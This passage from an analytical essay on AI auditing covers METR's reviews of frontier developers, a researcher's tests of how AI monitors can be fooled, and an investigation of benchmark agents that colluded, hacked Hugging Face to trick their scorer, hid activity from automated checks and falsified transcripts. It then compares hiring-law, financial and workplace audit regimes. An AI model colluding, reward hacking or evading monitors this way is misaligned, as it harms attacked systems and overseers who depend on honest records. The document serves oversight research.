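METR was more critical of Anthropic's next report. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that the tests could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

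Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold. But according to its system card for the model, five of them had first chosen an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic had then contacted them. It wrote that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had taken a more pessimistic view of the model on reflection.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic then told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered that the model fell short. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR replied that the published sentence was inaccurate. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50 per cent, some of them only after the follow-up, and one had not directly answered. METR rated this a significant issue.

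The wording of the options affects the result much more than one answer in 16 does. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model could soon do the job, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any figure.

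METR had other complaints about the survey:

- Its title and opening line told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed a higher safety level, and the key question stood under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have nudged them towards safer answers. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.
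- Sixteen people is a small sample. If 17 per cent of all staff thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5 per cent of the time.

A pollster with no knowledge of machine learning could have raised all of these points with access to the questionnaire and the correspondence about the missing answer. Even without those documents, the pollster could have become suspicious because the system card had already mentioned the five changed answers.

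METR's other objections took more knowledge of AI research. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR pointed out that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if a model did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of the research. Anthropic had also assumed that models would automate AI research before other sciences, so it treated AI research as an early warning for them. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an argument for it. METR did not investigate the point in depth because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

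METR still agreed that the risk was very low. In a summary of the original review, METR (2026) explains that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. It relied instead on its own tests of the model, and on nobody having credibly reported the model automating a dangerous science after months of public use. The tests took technical skill, but anyone could have noticed the lack of reports, which is weaker evidence because a user who succeeded might not tell anyone.

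Judging by the published record, METR's review had a modest effect on Anthropic's report. METR received confidential material on 6 March, and sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. It then wrote two versions of the review. Both include the objections to the survey's design and to the overall argument. The original also criticises the sentence about the survey, but the updated version omits this because METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence. METR was still waiting for the revised report when it published both versions on 8 May. Anthropic's August report has sections on an updated threshold for automated AI research and on changes to how risk reports are reviewed, but their headings do not connect either change to METR.

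### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR studied automated research again in the autumn of 2026, this time with far more evidence. It spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR saw internal test scores and data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviewed the people who build them. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

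Anthropic had set an early warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August report, Anthropic denied that its models had reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

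Part of this finding depended more on access than on skill. Anthropic had three unreleased models that outperformed every public model, and any competent statistician with their scores could have fitted the lines. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, points out that someone who looked only at public models could explain the figures by a jump at one model, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that explanation hard to defend. An Anthropic system card had already put the rate at about 1.7 times the earlier one, and the internal scores raised the estimate to about 1.9. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9 estimate.

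Explaining why progress had sped up was much harder. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training. It thought other causes, such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. A lay reviewer could list the same explanations, but would have to rely on someone else to judge whether a new dataset could speed up progress for a year.

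METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about it. Readers of the public version are in the position of Hardwig's lay person. They cannot form their own view because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

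In staff surveys, employees who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, while METR estimated a twofold speedup in the company's overall progress. Both could be true, since speeding up some tasks can leave the slow ones unchanged. A reviewer who took the employees' figure as a measure of overall progress would have badly overestimated it.

Two weeks before these results, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another section of the same August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Together, the two reviews nearly provide a comparison of the same organisation with little access and with a lot, but they dealt with different questions, so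 any difference in their conclusions could be due to the subject rather than the level of access.

### The internal models of four companies

Often only a company's staff can use its most capable model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether such models could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of AI agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought. They also shared confidential information about the model's abilities, how their staff used and monitored AI, and how fast their models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four.

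METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one that was very hard to detect and shut down. It expected this to change within months as the models improved.

Customers had no access to the models, so they could not have tested the agents' means, and they could not have judged the opportunity without knowing how each company monitored its agents. But METR based its conclusions on system cards, published research and tests of public models as well as the private material. It found that agents had much worse judgement than human experts, which limits what the agents could accomplish. It also found that agents often broke rules and acted deceptively on hard tasks, which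 is relevant to motive.

The evidence on opportunity included a test that required a specialist. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR (2026) adds in a June progress report that the researcher, playing the part of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

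METR still thought that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. The researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, and monitors able to read those notes would have caught the researcher almost at once. An AI model does its planning in a chain of thought that monitors can read. A lay reader who heard only about the attacks would have thought the monitoring nearly useless and been far too alarmed. METR's conclusion is reassuring only while models have to write such plans down and do so openly, and a reviewer needs to know how the models work to judge how long that will last.

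In October 2026, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, ran a similar three-week test at OpenAI and also found several new weaknesses.

METR needed the companies' cooperation for the Frontier Risk Report, and this limited what it published. A company could have silently dropped out any time before approving the use of its information. METR also admits that wanting to keep good working relationships affected some of its decisions. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions. Readers therefore cannot tell which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards. METR's technical expertise could not fill this gap, because the gap comes from what METR agreed not to publish.

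### Six days with the Hugging Face records

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a test program. Each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could study the intrusion into its own systems, but only OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, which included their reasoning.

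OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits to run OpenAI's models on the data.

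The two sides agreed on seven questions beforehand. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations in general, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The last column below is an estimate of what each answer required, not a METR measurement.

| Question | METR's answer | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model (about 95 per cent of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5 per cent) | Labels in the records, and OpenAI's word on what the research model was for |
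| What were the agents told to do? | Break into a test program, using one specified weakness only | Reading the prompts |
| In what order did things happen? | Contact between agents from 8 July, the attack from 11 July, a decline from 12 July | Programming, because the transcripts gave no times for individual actions |
| How did the agents reason? | They often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and joined in to help one another | Reading, for a single agent; sampling and software, to find out how common it was |
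| Did they conceal what they did? | Often from automatic checks, rarely from people | Security expertise |
| Did they work together? | Yes, on large joint projects with coordinators | Reading, for the outline; technical knowledge, for the projects |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, because many tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat | Security expertise, to tell an impossible task from a hard one |

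A lawyer could have understood some of the evidence as well as an engineer. For example, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", where HF stands for Hugging Face. But most messages were in dense private jargon, and even the reviewers could not work out some phrases. A lay reader would also have had trouble finding a revealing sentence among thousands of pages, or knowing whether it was typical.

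METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. This was perhaps the most surprising finding, since an outsider might have assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. To identify the motive, the reviewers had to follow the plan through the messages and reasoning of many agents. An expert with only Hugging Face's records would have had little chance of finding it.

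The original plan gave the reviewers two days, from 29 to 31 July. If the investigation had ended then, they would have had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection is useful for learning how the attack happened but misleading about how many agents took part, because an agent that refused to join would have left fewer of those signs.

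The reviewers asked how OpenAI had put the dataset together, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear this up and run more experiments. Their second report still noted gaps. For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, some of which the reviewers had already seen. That made about 1,300 transcripts in all, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

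The extra data corrected a basic misunderstanding. The reviewers had thought that a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was a name, usually that of an agent that had coordinated much of the work. They had the skill to understand this earlier but lacked the records that made it clear.

To find out how complete the new dataset was, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the dataset included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that it held a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself. An accountant would recognise the method, which is like drawing invoices at random and looking for them in the ledger. An accountant would also know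 that even if the reviewers had traced all 100 messages, about 3 per cent of all messages could still have come from agents missing from the data.

OpenAI had also shut down the research model, so the reviewers could not question it or rerun the situation under different conditions. They could ask for more records but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreement excluded several questions a principal might care about most, such as whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.

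### Handing the reading to AI agents

The reviewers could not read the transcripts themselves because most were very long, often many millions of tokens (words or word fragments). Even at an average of one million tokens each, the full set would have come to about a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to finish it. On the last visit, OpenAI let the reviewers process 400 million tokens a minute, so a model could in principle have gone through a set that size in under four minutes.

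The reviewers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents, which often directed other agents, searched for patterns and picked out a few passages for the reviewers to inspect. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to get through. METR describes the agents as "often-unreliable" and says it had to defer to them to a substantial extent.

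Some of their mistakes were crude. While preparing a chart, one agent overlooked a large amount of data, and the reviewers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and METR could not rule out subtler changes.

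The reviewers checked the work in several ways. They read selected passages by hand, although these were hard to understand without a lot of context. They changed their instructions when the results were poor. They also compared their estimates of the missing times of the agents' actions with 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. This was the cleanest check because the exact times came from a separate source.

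Reviewers checking by hand could catch false alarms more easily than missed cases. One search of all the transcripts, for agents that had considered alerting a human to the misconduct, returned ten hits. The reviewers accepted only three to six of them, and the agent did not go on to alert anyone in any of those. To estimate how many cases the search missed, someone would have to read transcripts it did not flag or test it on known cases. METR came across several cases that another of its searches had missed.

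Another weakness was that the reviewers often searched only 10 to 30 transcripts, to save time on the first visits. If a behaviour is present in one transcript in 20, a random sample of 30 would miss it more than a fifth of the time, even if the search made no mistakes. The results also depended on how the reviewers defined the behaviour. Under strict criteria, at least 20 per cent of the agents appeared to have shown an interest in one kind of misconduct, and under looser criteria about 50 per cent did.

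A second AI opinion did not always help much. One of the attacking agents had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the AI agent that summarised the submission did not make clear that it was deceptive. The reviewers asked another agent to check the summary, and it suggested that the summary might have been too harsh, because the other attackers had approved the change. Both of the reviewers' agents ran on models from the same company. They may have shared a tendency that METR had noticed in GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. If so, the second opinion carries little weight under Goldman's argument.

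METR itself raises an objection to using GPT-5.6 Sol to help sort the evidence. OpenAI, the company under investigation, makes the model, and copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model's output was deceptive or slanted, and feared that reading about agents that colluded might make the model more likely to collude too.

METR replies that it noticed no lies, although it is not confident that it would have. It also argues that without AI help, a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. That is a good reason to use AI for some of the reading, but it does not explain why the reviewers needed this particular model. A model from another company would likely have made different mistakes, but OpenAI would probably have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. The reviewers could have avoided this by running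 an openly available model on OpenAI's machines, perhaps with weaker results. Having two unrelated models read even a few dozen of the same transcripts would have given some idea of how much the choice of model mattered.

A lay principal could have raised this objection, since asking who made the tool takes no technical knowledge. Working out which findings it could undermine is harder. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people depends heavily on the model's honesty, but the count of messages hardly does.

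Companies face the same problem when they search their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The AI agents that searched for transcripts to scan had missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. METR's involvement had exposed the error before its staff read any of those transcripts. Any outsider entitled to ask for a complete set of records might have had the same effect.

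Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

This is encouraging, but four successes are weak evidence. A search that catches 80 per cent of incidents would find all four about 41 per cent of the time. All four also occurred in tests built by the same partner, so they may have been unusually similar. An outside reviewer could test the search properly by hiding a few dozen invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many Claude found. Anyone could count the results, but only engineers could write incidents realistic enough to make the test fair.

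## Audit regimes and representative bodies that rely on non-specialists

Since July 2023, New York City has required outside audits of software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The auditors need no qualification in AI or statistics. Hiring software is much simpler than frontier AI, but several groups of researchers and one government office have examined how well the scheme works.

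### New York's hiring law

The law, Local Law 144, applies when an employer relies on a tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human judgement. The employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

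The audit consists mainly of division. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor works out what share of candidates the tool puts forward, and compares it with the share in the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool advances 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 lets employers keep using the tool if they publish the figure.

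Anyone can do this division, but it is harder to know whether it includes the right people. Suppose a tool advances 120 of 400 men and 100 of 400 women, giving a ratio of 0.83. The auditor leaves out a further 200 applicants who did not state their sex. If 50 of them were men, of whom 15 advanced, and 150 were women, of whom 15 advanced, the rates for all applicants are 30 per cent for men and 20.9 per cent for women, and the ratio falls to 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 published audit reports and found that ratios below 0.8 could be going undetected because demographic data were missing.

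The city expects auditors to be independent but does not test their competence, and no body accredits them. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked under the law. Some based their claim to competence on social statistics or software engineering, others on occupational psychology or experience in personnel departments, and a few worked for law firms. They disagreed about what an auditor was. Some thought an auditor should never advise the client, while others sold advice along with the audit. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and counted it as independent.

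*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female. If the client had then assigned a sex to each applicant at random, the figures would have hidden any real difference between men and women.

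Many of the auditors' difficulties had little to do with skill. Employers usually rent their hiring tools from software vendors. The law does not cover these vendors, and some withheld data because it was sensitive or confidential. One auditor had to be "aggressive" with a vendor to get what the audit needed. Another found that some clients shared little data until the first results looked bad, then gave full access.

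For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched in autumn 2023 for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers. They searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The study confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since they may have had no such tool or may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Outsiders cannot check that decision. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. These 23 presumably hired no auditors, so stricter qualifications for auditors would have made no difference there.

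The students had trouble even with confirming that a document exists, which takes the least technical skill of the five audit tasks. Only 31 per cent of the records they flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. Some false positives were inevitable, because the students had had an hour's training and were told to include anything plausible. But they also struggled to tell bias audits from privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits.

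The published reports are probably not typical either. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas. Its reasons are unknown, but an employer that publishes a low ratio may face a discrimination suit, while the fine for publishing nothing is at most $547,500 a year. Anyone who treats the published reports as typical could therefore be misled even if the auditors made no mistakes.

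The required audit also does not test whether the tool works. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview program entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. A program that assigned scores at random would do well in a bias audit, because its impact ratios would be close to 1. The reporter exposed the fault without technical training, using a test that the audit does not require.

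Frontier AI has no counterpart to the impact ratio, a single figure that the law defines and any auditor can compute. Auditors of frontier AI have to decide what to measure, so a lack of skill should do more damage there than in New York. The problems of scope, missing data and selective publication could arise in either case because they do not depend on the measure.

### One problem or seventeen

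In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law. The Comptroller's staff and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had both examined the audits published by the same 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results.

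Skill may account for part of the gap, since it takes some statistics to notice a fault in an audit's data or methods. But method clearly played a role too. The department's staff did not use their formal procedure, the Enforcement Workbook, or consult the city's technology office about possible violations, though they could have done both. The Comptroller's staff belonged to a division that audits government agencies, and neither account of their work mentions machine-learning specialists. A careful reader with a list of the legal requirements could find a missing web page or an auditor with a financial tie to the client.

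The department's staff could separate the causes by reviewing the 32 companies twice more, first with the workbook and enough time but no outside help, and then with the technology office's help. Any improvement in the first round would be due to method and effort, and any further improvement in the second would be due mostly to expertise. Until then, the gap of 16 is better evidence for following a procedure than for hiring engineers.

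The larger count may not be more accurate. The department declined to investigate all the possible violations, so some may not be real. An office that audits other agencies has a reason to report many faults, and an understaffed agency has a reason to find few. Both teams were reviewing published summaries, so they may also have missed faults that a statistician with the underlying data would have found.

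One of the Comptroller's most useful tests required only phone calls. Staff called the city's information line with complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. In its response to the audit, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But it relied mainly on complaints to find violations, so a faulty complaints line would leave it with little evidence.

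The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and promised to consult the technology office. By November 2026 the city had also expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). A regulator that receives audits of frontier models could end up like the department in 2025, with reports on file that nobody has examined closely. Staff using only a checklist would also find fewer faults, because nobody has yet settled what a good audit of a frontier model must contain.

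### Accountants who rely on specialists

Financial auditors have long dealt with evidence from outside their field. A bank may own securities that nobody trades, and an oil company's accounts depend on how much oil is underground. The accountant who signs the audit usually cannot estimate the value of the securities or the amount of oil, so the profession has rules for relying on specialists who can. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who audit under Local Law 144, borrows from financial audit by having auditors check a hiring tool against fixed criteria.

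Two standards set out the rules for specialists. Auditors in many countries follow International Standard on Auditing 620 (ISA 620). AS 1210 comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, and it covers outside specialists whom the auditor hires. Under ISA 620, the auditor has to:

1. decide whether the audit needs expertise outside accounting and auditing;
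2. assess the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity;
3. learn enough about the expert's field to set the task and judge the result;
4. agree with the expert on the scope of the work and on who does what;
5. evaluate the findings, including the assumptions, methods and source data behind them;
6. arrange more work if the findings are not good enough.

AS 1210 similarly requires the auditor to do additional checks or hire another specialist if the first has a tie to the company that affects objectivity. For specialists who work for the company under audit, PCAOB rules require stronger evidence the more the company can influence their judgement. If the same principle applied to an AI developer's own testers, they would come under the closest scrutiny.

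Under ISA 620, the auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion and, if that opinion is clean, normally may not mention the expert in the report. The auditor therefore has a strong reason to question the expert. The duty to learn enough about the expert's field in effect legally requires something like the interactional expertise that Collins and Evans describe.

It is less certain that auditors follow these rules. *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* (Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous, 2015) draws on interviews with 24 experienced auditors about estimates such as the value of assets without a market price. The auditors tended to check the pieces of management's calculation one by one, and seldom asked whether the estimate as a whole made sense. This fits the drift towards easy checks that Michael Power described.

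Griffith (2020), in *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values*, interviewed auditors and valuation specialists and found that some auditors protected their authority over the audit by making the specialists' work conform to their own view. A specialist's doubts might then never reach the people who rely on the audit, even if the specialist was right. The auditors in the experiment by Shenoy and colleagues likewise made little use of their AI reports. Griffith's interviews cannot establish how often overriding specialists spoils a financial audit, but they suggest that adding a specialist to the team helps only if the lead auditor is willing to change the conclusion.

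Valuing an untraded security is also easier to supervise than testing a frontier model. Valuation specialists have professional qualifications and accepted methods, they can often compare their figure with the prices of similar assets, and PCAOB inspectors re-examine a sample of audits. A lead auditor in frontier AI would have to assess a specialist's competence with few of these aids.

### Financial experts on audit committees

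The auditor of a listed company reports to its audit committee, a small group of directors who oversee the accounts. As the auditor's principal, the committee has to interpret an expert's report. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American companies have had to disclose whether the committee includes a financial expert and, if not, why. The main stock exchanges expect the other members to be able to read a financial statement.

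Audit committees with a financial expert seem to do better. *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2004) compared 88 companies that had to correct their published accounts with 88 similar ones that did not. The companies that had to make corrections were less likely to have a financial expert on the committee. They were also less likely to have a fully independent committee that met at least four times a year, so diligence and independence may matter as well as skill. This doesn't prove that the experts prevented errors, because well-run companies may be more likely to appoint them.

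The kind of expertise may also matter. *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (DeFond, Hann and Hu, 2005) studied 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees. Share prices tended to rise when the new member was an expert in accounting, but not when the member counted as a financial expert for other reasons, such as having run a company. The study measured what investors believed rather than what problems the new members caught. Still, a rule requiring "AI expertise" on an oversight body would be similarly ambiguous, since a former head of a software company might qualify without ever having tested a model.

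*Evaluating Financial Reporting Quality* (McDaniel, Martin and Maines, 2002) reports an experiment in which audit managers and recent graduates of an executive business course assessed the quality of financial reports. The managers represented experts, and the graduates represented directors who could read accounts but were not experts. The graduates were more likely to raise concerns about one-off items and subjects prominent in the business press, while the managers were more likely to question recurring items that seldom made the news.

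The experiment was small and examined people's worries, so it does not give error rates for the two groups. But the pattern would matter a great deal in frontier AI. A director who followed the news might ask whether users can get a model to break its safety rules, but not think to ask how much time the testers gave it for each task.

### Works councils and their experts

In Germany, a company's employees can elect a works council to represent them. Its members are ordinary employees, and the law does not expect them to understand machine learning. But an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce a system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

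Section 80(3) of Germany's Works Constitution Act lets a works council bring in an outside expert if it needs one to do its job. The council and the employer first have to agree on the details, and the employer pays. Since June 2021, the Act has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. Before then, employers could argue that the council did not need an expert, and the courts expected it to try sources inside the company first. The council and the employer can also agree on a permanent expert.

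The change removed only one possible dispute. The two sides must still agree on the person, the fee and the questions, or go to court. The Works Constitution Act also does not define AI, so an employer can argue that a tool does not count as AI, much as employers in New York can conclude that their software is exempt.

This arrangement leaves lay representatives in charge and gives them technical help that answers to them. It largely avoids the conflict of interest of a developer choosing its own auditor, although the employer has some influence over the choice because its agreement is required. The council still faces Goldman's problem of choosing an expert whose skill its members cannot assess. The expert may also have little to examine if the employer bought the tool and the vendor keeps the details secret.

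Research on works councils and AI consists largely of case studies. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) describes how worker representatives at call centres in Germany and Norway used their bargaining rights and data protection law to limit how employers monitored individuals. Such cases are evidence that a lay body can influence how an employer uses a tool, but not that it can tell whether the tool works as the vendor claims. No one seems to have published data on how often councils have used the 2021 rule or what their experts found.

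The councils' power also has limits. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The employer could not see what employees typed, so the court did not consider this a way of monitoring them.

The German rule is a better model for employees of an AI company, or of one of its customers, than for the public at large. A council judges a tool in a workplace its members know well and can watch what happens after the tool arrives, whereas a representative of the public would have to judge a frontier model with many uses, including some nobody has thought of yet.

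### Boards and trusts that oversee AI developers

Some AI companies have set up oversight bodies whose members come from mixed backgrounds. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors, a number that grows over time to a majority. In 2023, Anthropic said it wanted trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Of the first five, only Paul Christiano was known for machine-learning research, and he left in 2024.

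A committee of OpenAI's board can delay the release of a model until the company has dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI announced this arrangement in September 2024, the chair was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, and the other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a lawyer. This membership resembles that of an audit committee with one expert, but OpenAI does not publish minutes that would show what the members noticed or missed.

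Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when it briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. She said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so that it could not know how well they worked. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, responded that an outside review had found that concerns about product safety were not the reason for the dismissal. If Toner is right, the board lacked accurate information, even though it had the power to dismiss Altman and the technical skill of the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who was a member.

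These bodies deal with frontier AI itself, so comparing them with third-party auditors doesn't require an analogy from another field. But they are part of the company and depend on its staff for information more than an outside auditor with good access would.

### What lay members can contribute

The best arguments for lay members hold even if those members cannot read a test log. People who live with the effects of a system may know of harms that its designers did not think to measure. New York's Local Law 144 requires figures on sex and race but not on age or disability, so an auditor who did only what it requires would not look for age bias. Yet Wright and colleagues mention that the first case of algorithmic hiring bias that federal regulators settled, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. A job seeker in their sixties on an oversight panel probably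 would have asked about age.

While the city was drafting the law's final rules, civil society groups warned that the phrase "substantially assist" would let employers declare themselves exempt. Businesses wanted to keep the phrase, and the city kept it. The replies that Wright and colleagues later received from employers are what one would expect if the warning was right, although some of those employers may really have been exempt. Some of the groups employed researchers, but the warning was about law and incentives and required no knowledge of machine learning. Labour unions, which represent many of the people affected, hardly took part in the consultation.

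Lay members can also hold a mandate from the people they speak for, who choose them and can replace them. An auditor's duty to those people is less clear. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that candidates and companies have very different needs, and did not see satisfying both as part of the job.

A mandate matters most where an audit depends on value judgements. The 10 per cent threshold in the bank example reflected a judgement that releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as holding back a harmless one. A public that thought it 19 times as bad would want a threshold of 5 per cent. An engineer can estimate the chance that a given model is dangerous, but is no better placed than anyone else to decide which of these ratios is right.

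Lay members can also insist on reasons. A company that has to explain to a works council why it left a group of users out of a test may find that it has no good reason. However, the experiments on debate and consultancy suggest that asking for reasons is a weak safeguard if only the company answers, so the panel should also hear from an independent specialist.

Having a mandate or experience of the harms does not enable someone to recognize a badly done test. If a panel of 12 elected representatives replaced the lay reader in the bank example, all 12 would vote to approve the weakly tested model, because none of them would know that the testing was weak.

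A rule like the German one could combine the two kinds of contribution. The representatives would choose the threshold, and their own expert, paid by the developer, would examine how hard the testers had tried.

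## What laws and standards require of auditors of frontier AI

The German rule lets the people affected by a system choose an expert, but none of the main laws and standards on auditing frontier AI does. The European Commission can appoint experts, but elsewhere the developer usually picks the auditor, and most of the rules set some test of competence that the auditor must meet. How useful the test is depends on who applies it and what evidence the auditor can then demand.

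In the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or through independent experts, who may come from a scientific panel that advises it. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories promise to use qualified outside evaluators. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), an older law, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an audit every year.

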